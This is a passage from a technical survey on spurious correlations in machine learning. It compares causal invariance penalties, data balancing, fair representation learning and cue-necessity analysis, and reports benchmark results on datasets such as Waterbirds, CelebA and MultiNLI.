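The marginal penalty compares the predictions for A = 0 with those for A = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each class and adds the results. A larger λ enforces the condition more strictly.

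In one experiment, researchers planted a cue in Amazon clothing reviews by changing common words, such as "the" to "thexxxxx", and trained BERT to predict the reviewer's score. The score causes the text, so in theory the conditional penalty is the better choice. When they switched the cue in the test reviews, the model trained with this penalty changed its prediction for 1.4% of them, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy.

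They also used real sentiment as the attribute. One model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, which is an effect of the text. Another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which is a cause of the text. In both cases, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the model less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, and gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. The marginal penalty made the clothing-tag model more sensitive to sentiment than it was with no penalty. On MultiNLI, the conditional penalty slightly lowered average accuracy but greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal penalty didn't improve it.

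These results support matching the penalty to the data, but they don't separate the effect of causal direction from that of confounding versus selection. The helpfulness data combined the causal direction with a simulated confounder, while the clothing-tag data combined the anti-causal direction with a correlation created by selection. No experiment combined the causal direction with selection, where the theory predicts that the conditional penalty should perform better. Veitch and colleagues simulated the confounder by requiring more votes for a "helpful" label at one level of sentiment than at the other, so sentiment affected the label directly and there was no separate common cause. The label is still a collider in that graph, so the marginal rule holds.

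Kaur and colleagues built CACM, a method that applies a penalty matched to the type of each attribute, as specified by the user. The task in Colored MNIST is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in another, but for only 10% in the test environment. Random errors in 25% of the labels limit accuracy to 75%. CACM scored 70.4%, compared with 30.9% for ERM.

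That difference says little about choosing the right penalty, because CACM received the colour of every training image and ERM did not. A test on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, is more informative. Lighting correlated strongly with the category in training but not in the test environment. The researchers compared four penalties that all used the lighting labels:

| | Ignoring the environment | Within each environment |
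|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the category | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% | 85.4% |

The lighting depends on the category, so the correct penalty compares images within each category. It must also compare them within each environment, because the environments contain different toys, which makes X_c correlate with the environment. Comparing within categories raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and comparing within environments raised it by 4 to 6. The 79.7% in the table comes from a penalty that suits the type of correlation but does not account for the difference in toys.

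All four penalties beat ERM, which scored 65.5%, so on this dataset even a mismatched penalty was better than no penalty. However, a mismatched penalty was riskier than the correct one. As λ increased, accuracy fell below 40% with a penalty that ignored the category but stayed about the same with the correct penalty.

On Waterbirds, how researchers implemented a penalty mattered at least as much as which rule it enforced. CACM had a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%. C-MMD, an existing method, enforces the same conditional rule and received the same background labels, but scored 77.0%. CDANN, another conditional method, scored 69.9%. DANN, which enforces the marginal rule and should be wrong for this dataset, scored 78.5%. ERM scored 66.0%. The theory explains why the marginal rule should do worse as the penalty becomes strict, but it doesn't predict how real methods rank at the settings people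 choose.

Kaur and colleagues' main experiments cover only the causal and independent types. They tested the confounded and selected types on synthetic data, where each input consisted of two numbers, the causal feature and the attribute. The conditional penalty did better for the causal and selected types, and the marginal penalty did better for the confounded type. These results confirm the mathematics, but a network that has to extract both features from an image faces a harder problem.

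### Finding out the type

The independent type is easy to recognise, because a statistical test can show whether an attribute and the label correlate. The other three are harder to tell apart, for the same reason that two different processes gave identical counts in the coin example. Kaur and colleagues describe a test that works if there are several environments, the causal features don't correlate with the environment, every attribute is on record and all the correlated attributes have the same type:

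1. If the label is independent of the environment once we know the attributes, the type is selected.
2. If not, and the input is independent of the environment once we know the attributes and the label, the type is causal.
3. Otherwise it is confounded.

When the causal features correlate with the environment, as in small NORB, this test fails and someone has to supply the type.

Kaur and colleagues argue that people often know the type from how the data were produced. That is true of Waterbirds, whose makers chose the backgrounds, but one of the paper's own examples is less clear. In a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, certain regions are over-represented for certain labels because images from there were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues call region a confounded attribute because nobody used the label to decide which images to take. But if some combinations of region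 and land use were more likely to enter the dataset than others, the correlation between them is a selection effect, regardless of intent. If the land use label comes from someone looking at the image, the two readings require different penalties.

### Balancing can fail for causal reasons

Balancing seems to avoid this problem because it acts on the data instead of on a model's predictions. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that its success depends on the causal graph too. They study *joint balancing*, which gives each example the weight

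P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a)

so that label and attribute become independent while each stays as common as before. Balancing only the classes doesn't do this and can even make the attribute less balanced. Suppose a quarter of patients are ill, all the ill ones come from hospital A, and so do a third of the healthy ones. Half of all patients then come from hospital A. After balancing the classes, two-thirds do.

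Schrouff and colleagues tried joint balancing on four tasks. In three of them, a network sorted MNIST digits into those below 5 and the rest, with coloured noise at the top of the image as the cue. The other task was to predict whether an Amazon review was helpful, with altered common words as the cue. They tested each model on data like its balanced training set and on data without any misleading link:

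| Task | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy without the link | Worst group without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour correlated with label | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, common cause | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, with a second cue | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, colour depends on label and attribute together | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the first task, where the label causes the shape of the digit and the colour depends only on the attribute. Without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 38.0%. In the third task, a green cross on the left or right of the image also correlated with the label. When the researchers balanced only the colour, the model used the cross to predict the label.

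The last task is the most surprising, because balancing can leave a shortcut even when there is no other cue. Schrouff and colleagues explain it with a feature X that is 1 if the label Y or the attribute A is 1, and 0 if both are 0. With Y and A as independent fair coins, the data are already balanced:

| Y | A | X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely. If X is 0, Y must be 0. If X is 1, Y is 1 in two rows out of three, so the best estimate is 2/3. When A is 1, X is always 1 and the model always estimates 2/3. When A is 0, X is 1 half the time, so the average estimate is 1/3. The model's predictions therefore depend on A even though A is independent of Y. A model that predicts 1 whenever X is 1 is also wrong whenever Y is 0 and A is 1.

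Balancing can't fix this because it only breaks the link between Y and A, which weren't linked here. The conditional penalty can help if the input also contains a clean feature, such as the shape of a digit. In the digit task, the penalty at medium strength markedly improved worst-group accuracy. In the task with the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues think the penalty made the model rely on the cross alone.

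### When balancing spoils the right penalty

The review task shows how two remedies can interfere. It belongs to the exceptional cell of the earlier table, since the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to the cue. X_c and A are independent in the original data, so the marginal penalty is correct. In the balanced data, however, the share of examples with a given X_c is

Q(x_c | a) = Σ P(x_c | a, y) × P(y), summed over the labels y

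Because the label is a collider, P(x_c | a, y) depends on a, and in general so does the sum.

The invented reviews make this concrete. Half of them are helpful, so P(y) is 0.5 for each label. Among the positive reviews, 64% of the helpful ones and 17% of the others are well written. Among the negative reviews, the figures are 83% and 36%. After balancing, the shares of well-written reviews are therefore:

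- positive reviews: 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 17% ≈ 40%
- negative reviews: 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 36% ≈ 60%

Both shares were 50% before balancing, which removed the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness but created one between sentiment and writing quality. A model that uses only writing quality now violates the marginal condition and still violates the conditional one, so either penalty would discourage use of the right feature.

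Balancing also leaves sentiment slightly useful for predicting helpfulness in this example. Among well-written reviews, 90% of the positive ones and 50% of the negative ones were helpful before balancing, compared with 79% and 70% afterward.

Schrouff and colleagues found the same interference in the Amazon reviews. With the original data, a medium or strong marginal penalty made accuracy nearly constant regardless of how strongly the cue correlated with the label. With balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy depend more on the cue, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths. In this case, they recommend using the penalty without first balancing the data. When the label causes the input and there is no second cue, balancing and the penalty are compatible in theory, though one may be redundant.

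This comparison is better evidence against balancing than another one they give, in which balancing lowered accuracy to 57.4%, from 65.8% for a model trained with only the classes balanced. Each model was tested on data like its own training set, so the 65.8% includes whatever the cue contributed. On data without the misleading link, the balanced model scored 58.3% and the model with only the classes balanced scored 55.8%.

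### Diagnosing a failure

Schrouff and colleagues also tried to infer the causal problem from how remedies failed on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to detect blond hair, which about half of the women and 7% of the men in the dataset have. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, well below the average of 83.9%.

Pretraining the network on ImageNet raised accuracy only to 72.6%, so they doubted that poor features were the main problem. They then trained on the unbalanced data with the conditional penalty. This should have helped if the problem was a feature that mixes label and attribute, as in the last digit task, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They concluded that another confounder was probably involved.

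The diagnosis is plausible but uncertain. The standard deviation across training runs was 17 points, larger than the score itself. The diagnosis also depends on the assumption that the label causes the image. If people labelled the photographs by looking at them, the image caused the label, and the conditional penalty may have been the wrong one.

### Removing an attribute from a model's features

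*Fair representation learning* is stricter than a penalty on predictions because it trains a network so that its internal features contain no information about an attribute such as sex or race. It often uses the kind of adversarial training that Stojnić and colleagues used against JPEG traces. The basic version enforces the marginal condition on the features.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked whether this can improve accuracy. Using the earlier division of an image into disease features (X_Z) and group features (X_A), they define two goals using *mutual information*, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent:

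- The method is *effective* if it removes information that ordinary training would have kept: I(A; ordinary features) > I(A; fair features) = 0 in the training data.
- It is *harmless* if the fair features are as informative about the label as the whole image: I(Y; fair features) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in the test data.

No method can achieve both if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The proof takes four steps:

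1. For the method to be effective, ordinary training must have kept information about the group.
2. Ideal ordinary training keeps that information only if it helps to predict the label. The training data must therefore be biased, in the sense that X_A adds something to X_Z.
3. Fair features can use only X_Z. For them to be harmless, X_A must add nothing in the test data.
4. If the two distributions are the same, X_A can't add something in one and nothing in the other.

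In the earlier example of two hospitals, the same shadow on an X-ray was much more likely to mean pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A model that can't tell the hospitals apart has to give such X-rays the same estimated chance of pneumonia at both, which makes it less accurate for new patients from those hospitals. Ignoring the hospital can improve the model's accuracy only where the hospital no longer helps predict pneumonia.

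The proof depends on its second step, which assumes that ordinary training ignores whatever doesn't help. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if a model has too little data or hasn't finished learning, and that removing an attribute might then help even on test data that match the training data. They doubt this matters much for large networks. Waterbirds fits poorly with that view, because networks trained by ERM use the background even though it adds no information beyond the bird itself.

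The result also concerns information about the label overall, so it doesn't rule out improving performance on the worst group while lowering the average, as the conditional penalty did on MultiNLI.

### When removal helps

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on the eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute from the earlier experiment on label bias. When the training and test data matched, fair representation learning never clearly beat ERM for either group, and it was sometimes worse.

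They then created three biased versions of each training set by altering half of the positive cases in one group, and tested the models on unaltered data:

| Disparity | Change to half of the group's positive cases | Result compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Made the images less sharp | Helped the affected group if the attribute was easy to read from the image |
| Prevalence | Removed them from the dataset | Little benefit |
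| Annotation | Labelled them negative | Little benefit |

The method's effectiveness therefore depended on the type of bias, but not in the way the path rules would suggest. In an annotation disparity, the group affects the label and the disease affects both the label and X_Z, so the path is X_Z ← disease → label ← group. The label is a collider, so X_Z is independent of the group and the marginal condition is correct. The method enforces that condition, yet it helped little. In a presentation disparity, the group affects the disease features directly, so X_Z satisfies neither condition, yet the method did best in this case.

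One possible reason is that, as Jones and colleagues stress, satisfying the right condition doesn't guarantee that a network finds the right features. Another is that they simulated the disparity with blur, which a network may be able to ignore without losing much. A disease that really looks different in two groups is harder to separate from the group. The result may therefore apply better to acquisition artifacts than to differences in the disease itself.

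Subgroup separability, or how easily a network could read the attribute from the image, had the clearest effect. With all three disparities combined, the method's advantage over ERM rose with separability. The method helped the affected group and left the other roughly unharmed when separability was high, but substantially harmed both groups when it was low. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features of a hard-to-read attribute are entangled with those of the disease, so removing one set damages the other. There is also less to gain in such cases, since they had earlier found that mislabelling one group did no measurable harm when networks could not easily recognise the group.

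As in that earlier experiment, only the chest X-rays have high separability, so other differences between the images may explain some of the pattern. The same trend appeared when the training and test data matched, which suggests that separability affects how much removal hurts as well as how much it helps.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with a version of the method that enforces the conditional condition and found the same trends. By the path rules, this version should have done better on the prevalence disparity, where the group is linked to X_Z only through the disease. Matching the condition to the graph evidently wasn't enough to make the method work.

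Testing such methods outside simulations is difficult because it requires biased training data and unbiased test data for the same task. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a real dataset, and anyone who had enough unbiased data could train on it directly. Jones and Glocker therefore define the fairest model as the one that would perform best on a dataset, which may be hypothetical, without any unfair causal links.

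## Cue relevance, type of shift and the choice of remedy

In theory, a correlation's causal route determines the right penalty, but it was a poor guide in the medical experiments. Researchers have proposed two other distinctions that depend on neither the causal route nor how the data were collected. The first is between cues that are irrelevant to the label and cues that are relevant only in context. The second is between shifts that change the link between a cue and the label once a model is in use and shifts that change the range of cues that appear.

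### Necessity and sufficiency

A director's name in a film review and the word "not" in a natural language inference example can both mislead a classifier. If a review calls "Spielberg's new film" brilliant, blanking out the name leaves the review positive. But if the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time, blanking out "not" makes the label impossible to determine. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, conclude that a model should ignore the name but has to use "not", together with the rest of the sentence.

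They define the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that an example with the cue and the label y would lose that label if something else replaced the cue. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to an example with neither would give it the label y. Writing Y(cue) and Y(no cue) for the label that an example would have with and without the cue,

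PN = P(Y(no cue) ≠ y | cue present, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(cue) = y | cue absent, Y ≠ y)

Both are averages, because a word can matter in one sentence and not in another. If the premise is that a woman was happy, a hypothesis in which she "angrily remarked" that something will not work contradicts it with or without the "not". Conversely, the name "Titanic" affects the sentiment of a review that puts another film on a similar level to it.

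Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They call a spurious cue *irrelevant* if its probability of necessity (PN) is low and *necessary* if its PN is high. To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the cue with something else that fitted the sentence, then relabelled 20 examples by hand. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, but enough to distinguish both from 0. "Necessary" is a strong word for a cue when replacing it left the label unchanged in about a quarter of cases.

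This distinction helps with a problem from the debate about single-word artifacts, where Eisenstein found no grounds for objecting to correlations with negation while accepting those with adjectives. On Joshi and colleagues' account, a model can use "not" but shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Testing for reliance on a cue

A simple test for reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as the director's name, is to replace the cue and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing a necessary cue should change the prediction, so the test has to use examples that share the cue but have different labels. HANS, a widely used test set, does this for word overlap. Every word of each hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only some hypotheses follow from it. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers.

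Changing the label while keeping the cue means changing something else, such as the grammar, and a model may fail because of that instead. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary examples from MultiNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were also in the premise. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, other | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, other |
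|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa's gap between the two labels is 43.7 points on HANS and 3.5 on MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". Some of the difference may also arise because overlap is complete in HANS but only high in the MultiNLI examples.

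Necessary cues can also be hard to find automatically. Alavi's search for shortcuts in MultiNLI returned stylistic cues, such as emotive language and long sentences, but did not return overlap in any of five runs. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, which neither the search's word statistics nor its language model captured. Augmenting the data based on this search did no better on HANS than augmenting it uniformly. *UNMASK* did find overlap, probably because its patterns can compare the premise with the hypothesis.

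### Balancing and deleting

To compare remedies, Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI with one irrelevant cue, "!!", and one necessary cue, word overlap. They added "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them neutral.

They first balanced the data so that each label was equally common with and without the cue. They then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. When the cue was "!!", models did about equally well on both groups. But models trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

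This is likely because high-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require only knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing removes a misleading correlation but does not add the second kind of knowledge, which has to come from more examples that require it or from better pretraining.

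The comparison favours the irrelevant cue because the researchers added "!!" to sentences that were otherwise alike. Naturally occurring cues rarely appear in such closely matched text. Reviews of films by famous directors may differ from other reviews in many respects, so a model trained on one group could do badly on the other even though the director's name is irrelevant. Training on only one group is also harsher than ordinary balancing, which keeps both.

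The second remedy was to delete the cue from the network's internal features. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction it uses in the features, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap had largely disappeared from the features, but accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap examples that were not entailments, the group that ordinary models get wrong. Deleting "!!" had little effect on accuracy. A network needs "not" to represent "not good", so deleting a necessary cue also removes the combinations that include it.

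Balancing leaves such combinations intact and can improve them. *UNMASK* used its verified cues to define groups, then retrained the last layer on data balanced across the groups. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. The same retraining did not help in sentiment classification, where *UNMASK* had found no cues that the model used.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a cue could be recovered from the features after training. Their measure, *compression*, is roughly how many times shorter a record of which examples contain the cue becomes for a reader who has the features. Higher values mean that the cue is easier to extract:

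| Training | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

The last two methods give less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model finds easy. None of the four methods made overlap or negation harder to extract, but two made "!!" much harder to extract. Subsampling weakened the "!!" cue, but a classifier could still detect it with 97.7% accuracy.

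An artificial task gives cleaner evidence, because the cue is the same in both versions. Each input was a row of ten whole numbers. In one version, the label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, and a 2 in the row had no effect. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the row reversed the label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the presence of a 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to extract from the representations of networks trained on the first version. It remained easy to extract from networks trained on the second version, even at zero correlation, because predicting the label required it.

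The task also exposes a flaw in the definitions. In the second version, adding a 2 flips the label, so the cue has a PS of 1 and a spuriousness of 0, even though the 2 alone does not predict the label when the data are balanced. PS measures whether a cue can change the label, not whether the cue determines the label by itself. The division into irrelevant and necessary cues is unaffected because it depends on PN.

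### "Not" in large language models

Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would handle necessary cues better because they had seen many more constructions. Recent models still have trouble with "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?". When the first answer was correct, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer to the negated question 60.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48.0%. The six open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%. In the remaining cases, the models repeated their first answer, which was now wrong, and they did so more often when they had been confident in it.

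These models give "not" too little weight, whereas a classifier that relies on the annotation artifact in SNLI gives it too much, answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears. In both cases the model fails to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. However, an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well be a typing error, and some of the repeated answers could come from models treating it as one.

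The failures also occur with statements that could not be mistaken for typing errors. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding "cannot" typically weakened open models' preference for the wrong answer without reversing it. Disabling some of the attention modules, which move information between words, largely restored the right preference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit of ethical decisions in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

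Yoon and colleagues reduced the failures with a training objective that requires a larger change in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer. This damaged the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. It increases the cue's influence on the model, unlike the remedy for an irrelevant cue, which reduces it.

Language models can also learn irrelevant cues. In one experiment, agents chose a search engine for a mathematics problem because of how the problem was formatted. That cue came from the experimenters' own training data, so the result shows what such models can learn, but not how often commercial models depend on irrelevant cues.

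Many cues, such as length in preference data, are irrelevant in some examples and necessary in others.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The second distinction describes how the data in use differ from the training data. Three papers sort these differences in similar ways. They are Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. An attribute here is something like the background or the time of day:

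| Training data | Ye, Li and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute correlates with the label | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation |
| Some attribute values are rare | Not counted | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance |
| Some attribute values are missing | Diversity shift | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalization |
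| Some labels are rare | Assumed absent | No separate type | Class imbalance |

The second and third rows include the kind of selection that narrows a dataset's coverage without creating a misleading correlation.

Ye, Li and colleagues give formulas for their two types. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in the test data. If z takes separate values, such as "land" and "water", then

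diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values found in only one of the two datasets

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, summed over values found in both, with the inner sum over labels

Both run from 0 to 1. The square root reduces the influence of values that are rare in either dataset.

In Waterbirds, water is behind 26% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. In training, 85% of the pictures with water show a waterbird. If waterbirds make up 23% of the test set too, that is also their share among its pictures with water. With two labels the inner sum is twice the difference, which cancels the ½, so the contributions are:

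- water: √(0.26 × 0.50) × (0.85 − 0.23) ≈ 0.22
- land: √(0.74 × 0.50) × (0.23 − 0.02) ≈ 0.13

The correlation shift is therefore about 0.35 and the diversity shift is 0. If all the test pictures showed birds in cities, the two datasets would share no backgrounds, so the correlation shift would be 0 and the diversity shift would be 1.

Real images come without a list of their features, so Ye, Li and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, then estimate both shifts from the features it learns. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one type of shift. The procedure needs labelled test data, so it suits describing a benchmark better than choosing a method before deployment.

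*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) restates the distinction in causal terms, attributing correlation shift to a hidden variable that correlates with both the label and some of the features. This explanation is too narrow, because in Waterbirds the label itself determined the background.

### Which methods beat ordinary training

Ye, Li and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost one for each on which it was below. The table shows ERM and every method that beat it on either type, with accuracies in percent:

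| Method | Diversity score | Mean accuracy, diversity | Correlation score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

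RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, MMD makes features similar across training environments, and SagNet reduces the influence of visual style. VREx evens out the loss between environments. No method beat ERM on both types of shift. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition suits every type of correlation, and they use this to explain such results.

The scores make the pattern look clearer than it is. MMD has a diversity score of +2 but a lower mean accuracy than ERM, because three gains of half a point or less count for more in the score than one loss of 4.3 points. The correlation scores of VREx and Group DRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where Group DRO's accuracy of 32.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. RSC, which supposedly suits diversity shift, was the best method on NICO, a dataset of photographs with correlation shift.

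Wiles and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies. They trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six image datasets, and controlled the type of shift. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change an attribute of an image, for example turning a red shape blue. Under low-data drift, it was pretraining on ImageNet. When some attribute values were missing altogether, pretraining and standard image augmentation were the most consistent.

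This is reasonable evidence for matching the remedy to the type of shift. Repainting creates the combinations that a correlated dataset lacks, while pretraining supplies general knowledge about unfamiliar conditions. But repainting requires labels for the attribute, and in this experiment the training data always included some uncorrelated examples.

The results depended on the dataset as well as the shift. Pretraining did not help on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Randomly altering colours was harmful there but essential on two sets of artificial images. Even swapping the label and the attribute could change the result. Every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name a shape's colour and some of the shapes were new, but not when the task was to name the shape and some of the colours were new. Wiles and colleagues concluded that one cannot choose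 the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

### Four subpopulation shifts

Yang and colleagues derive their four types by splitting the input x into core features, which represent the label, and an attribute a. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should stay valid in new data. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. Suppose a bird is too blurred to identify but has water behind it. The first factor is then 1. Water is behind 95% of the waterbirds in training and 26% of all training pictures, so the second factor is 0.95/0.26 ≈ 3.7. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training pictures, and multiplying the three factors gives an 85% probability that the bird is a waterbird. A spurious correlation or a skewed attribute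 distorts the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third.

They compared methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In the main comparison, nobody told the methods which attribute mattered. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for ERM and for two methods that train a network normally and then retrain its classifier on balanced data:

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | CRT | DFR |
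|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
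| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |

Yang and colleagues also balanced the classifier and the features separately, then averaged the results by each dataset's main type of shift. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlation and 11.9 for class imbalance. It did not raise accuracy for attribute imbalance and lowered it by 0.4 points for attribute generalization. Balancing during feature learning helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. They concluded that existing methods had made progress on spurious correlation and class imbalance but not on the other two shifts.

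The evidence is strong for class imbalance and weaker for spurious correlation. Without attribute labels, methods designed to balance groups can balance only the classes. The datasets with large gains all have class imbalance, so correcting the imbalance may account for much of the improvement. MetaShift, the only dataset whose sole listed shift is spurious correlation, barely benefited.

The choice of when to stop training mattered more than the choice of method. On six of the datasets, stopping when overall accuracy peaked lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no attribute labels. By comparison, ERM and DFR, the best method overall, were 6.3 points apart on average across all 12 datasets.

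Models with high worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, so a larger share of their positive predictions were wrong. In a test for a disease, that means more false alarms.

### When benchmarks disagree

If the type of shift determined the best method, benchmarks with the same type should rank methods similarly. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tested this with Yang and colleagues' published results. Rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, although both datasets have a spurious correlation and class imbalance. Rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, disagreed outright. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

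The disagreement with NICO++ is weaker evidence against the distinction than it seems. Yang and colleagues list three types of shift for NICO++, none of which is spurious correlation, so the taxonomy predicts a different ranking. The ranking is also unstable. In the comparison without attribute labels, DFR had the highest score on both datasets. Several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++ with no variation between runs, which suggests that its worst group contains very few images.

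Bell and colleagues proposed measuring how much a spurious correlation makes a task harder, instead of only naming the type of shift. They train one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, and compute

K = log [P(correct labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(the same labels | ERM model)]

A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps. K depends on the strength of the correlation, how easily a model can learn the cue and how hard the real task is, whereas a correlation coefficient measures only the first. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. The low value for MetaShift is consistent with the small gains on that dataset.

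They then used K to choose methods. For a new dataset, one computes K, finds the valid benchmark whose K is closest and uses the method that did best on it. A benchmark counted as valid if ERM did much worse on some groups than on others, if the methods' scores differed, and if its results agreed most with those of benchmarks with a similar K. MultiNLI and ImageNetBG failed at least one of these tests.

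This recipe matched or beat the alternatives on five of eight datasets. On average, though, it beat always using Group DRO by only about 0.3 points of worst-group accuracy, and it was about 0.5 points worse than always using simple resampling, mainly because of a poor choice on MetaShift. Resampling, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT all performed fairly consistently across benchmarks, so a team with no reliable information about the shift would lose little accuracy by starting with one of them. Computing K also requires group labels.

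### Larger pretrained models

Most of these comparisons used networks that are small by current standards. Ye, Li and colleagues used mainly ResNet-18, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still compares methods on ResNet-50 and BERT. The results therefore do not show whether the same methods would suit the same shifts in much larger models.

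Better pretraining may matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently and significantly as they moved from pretraining on ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k and then to SWAG, a still larger collection. In the Waterbirds tests by Rammohan and colleagues, using the larger pretrained network instead of the smaller one raised worst-group accuracy by about as much as DFR gained over ERM in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

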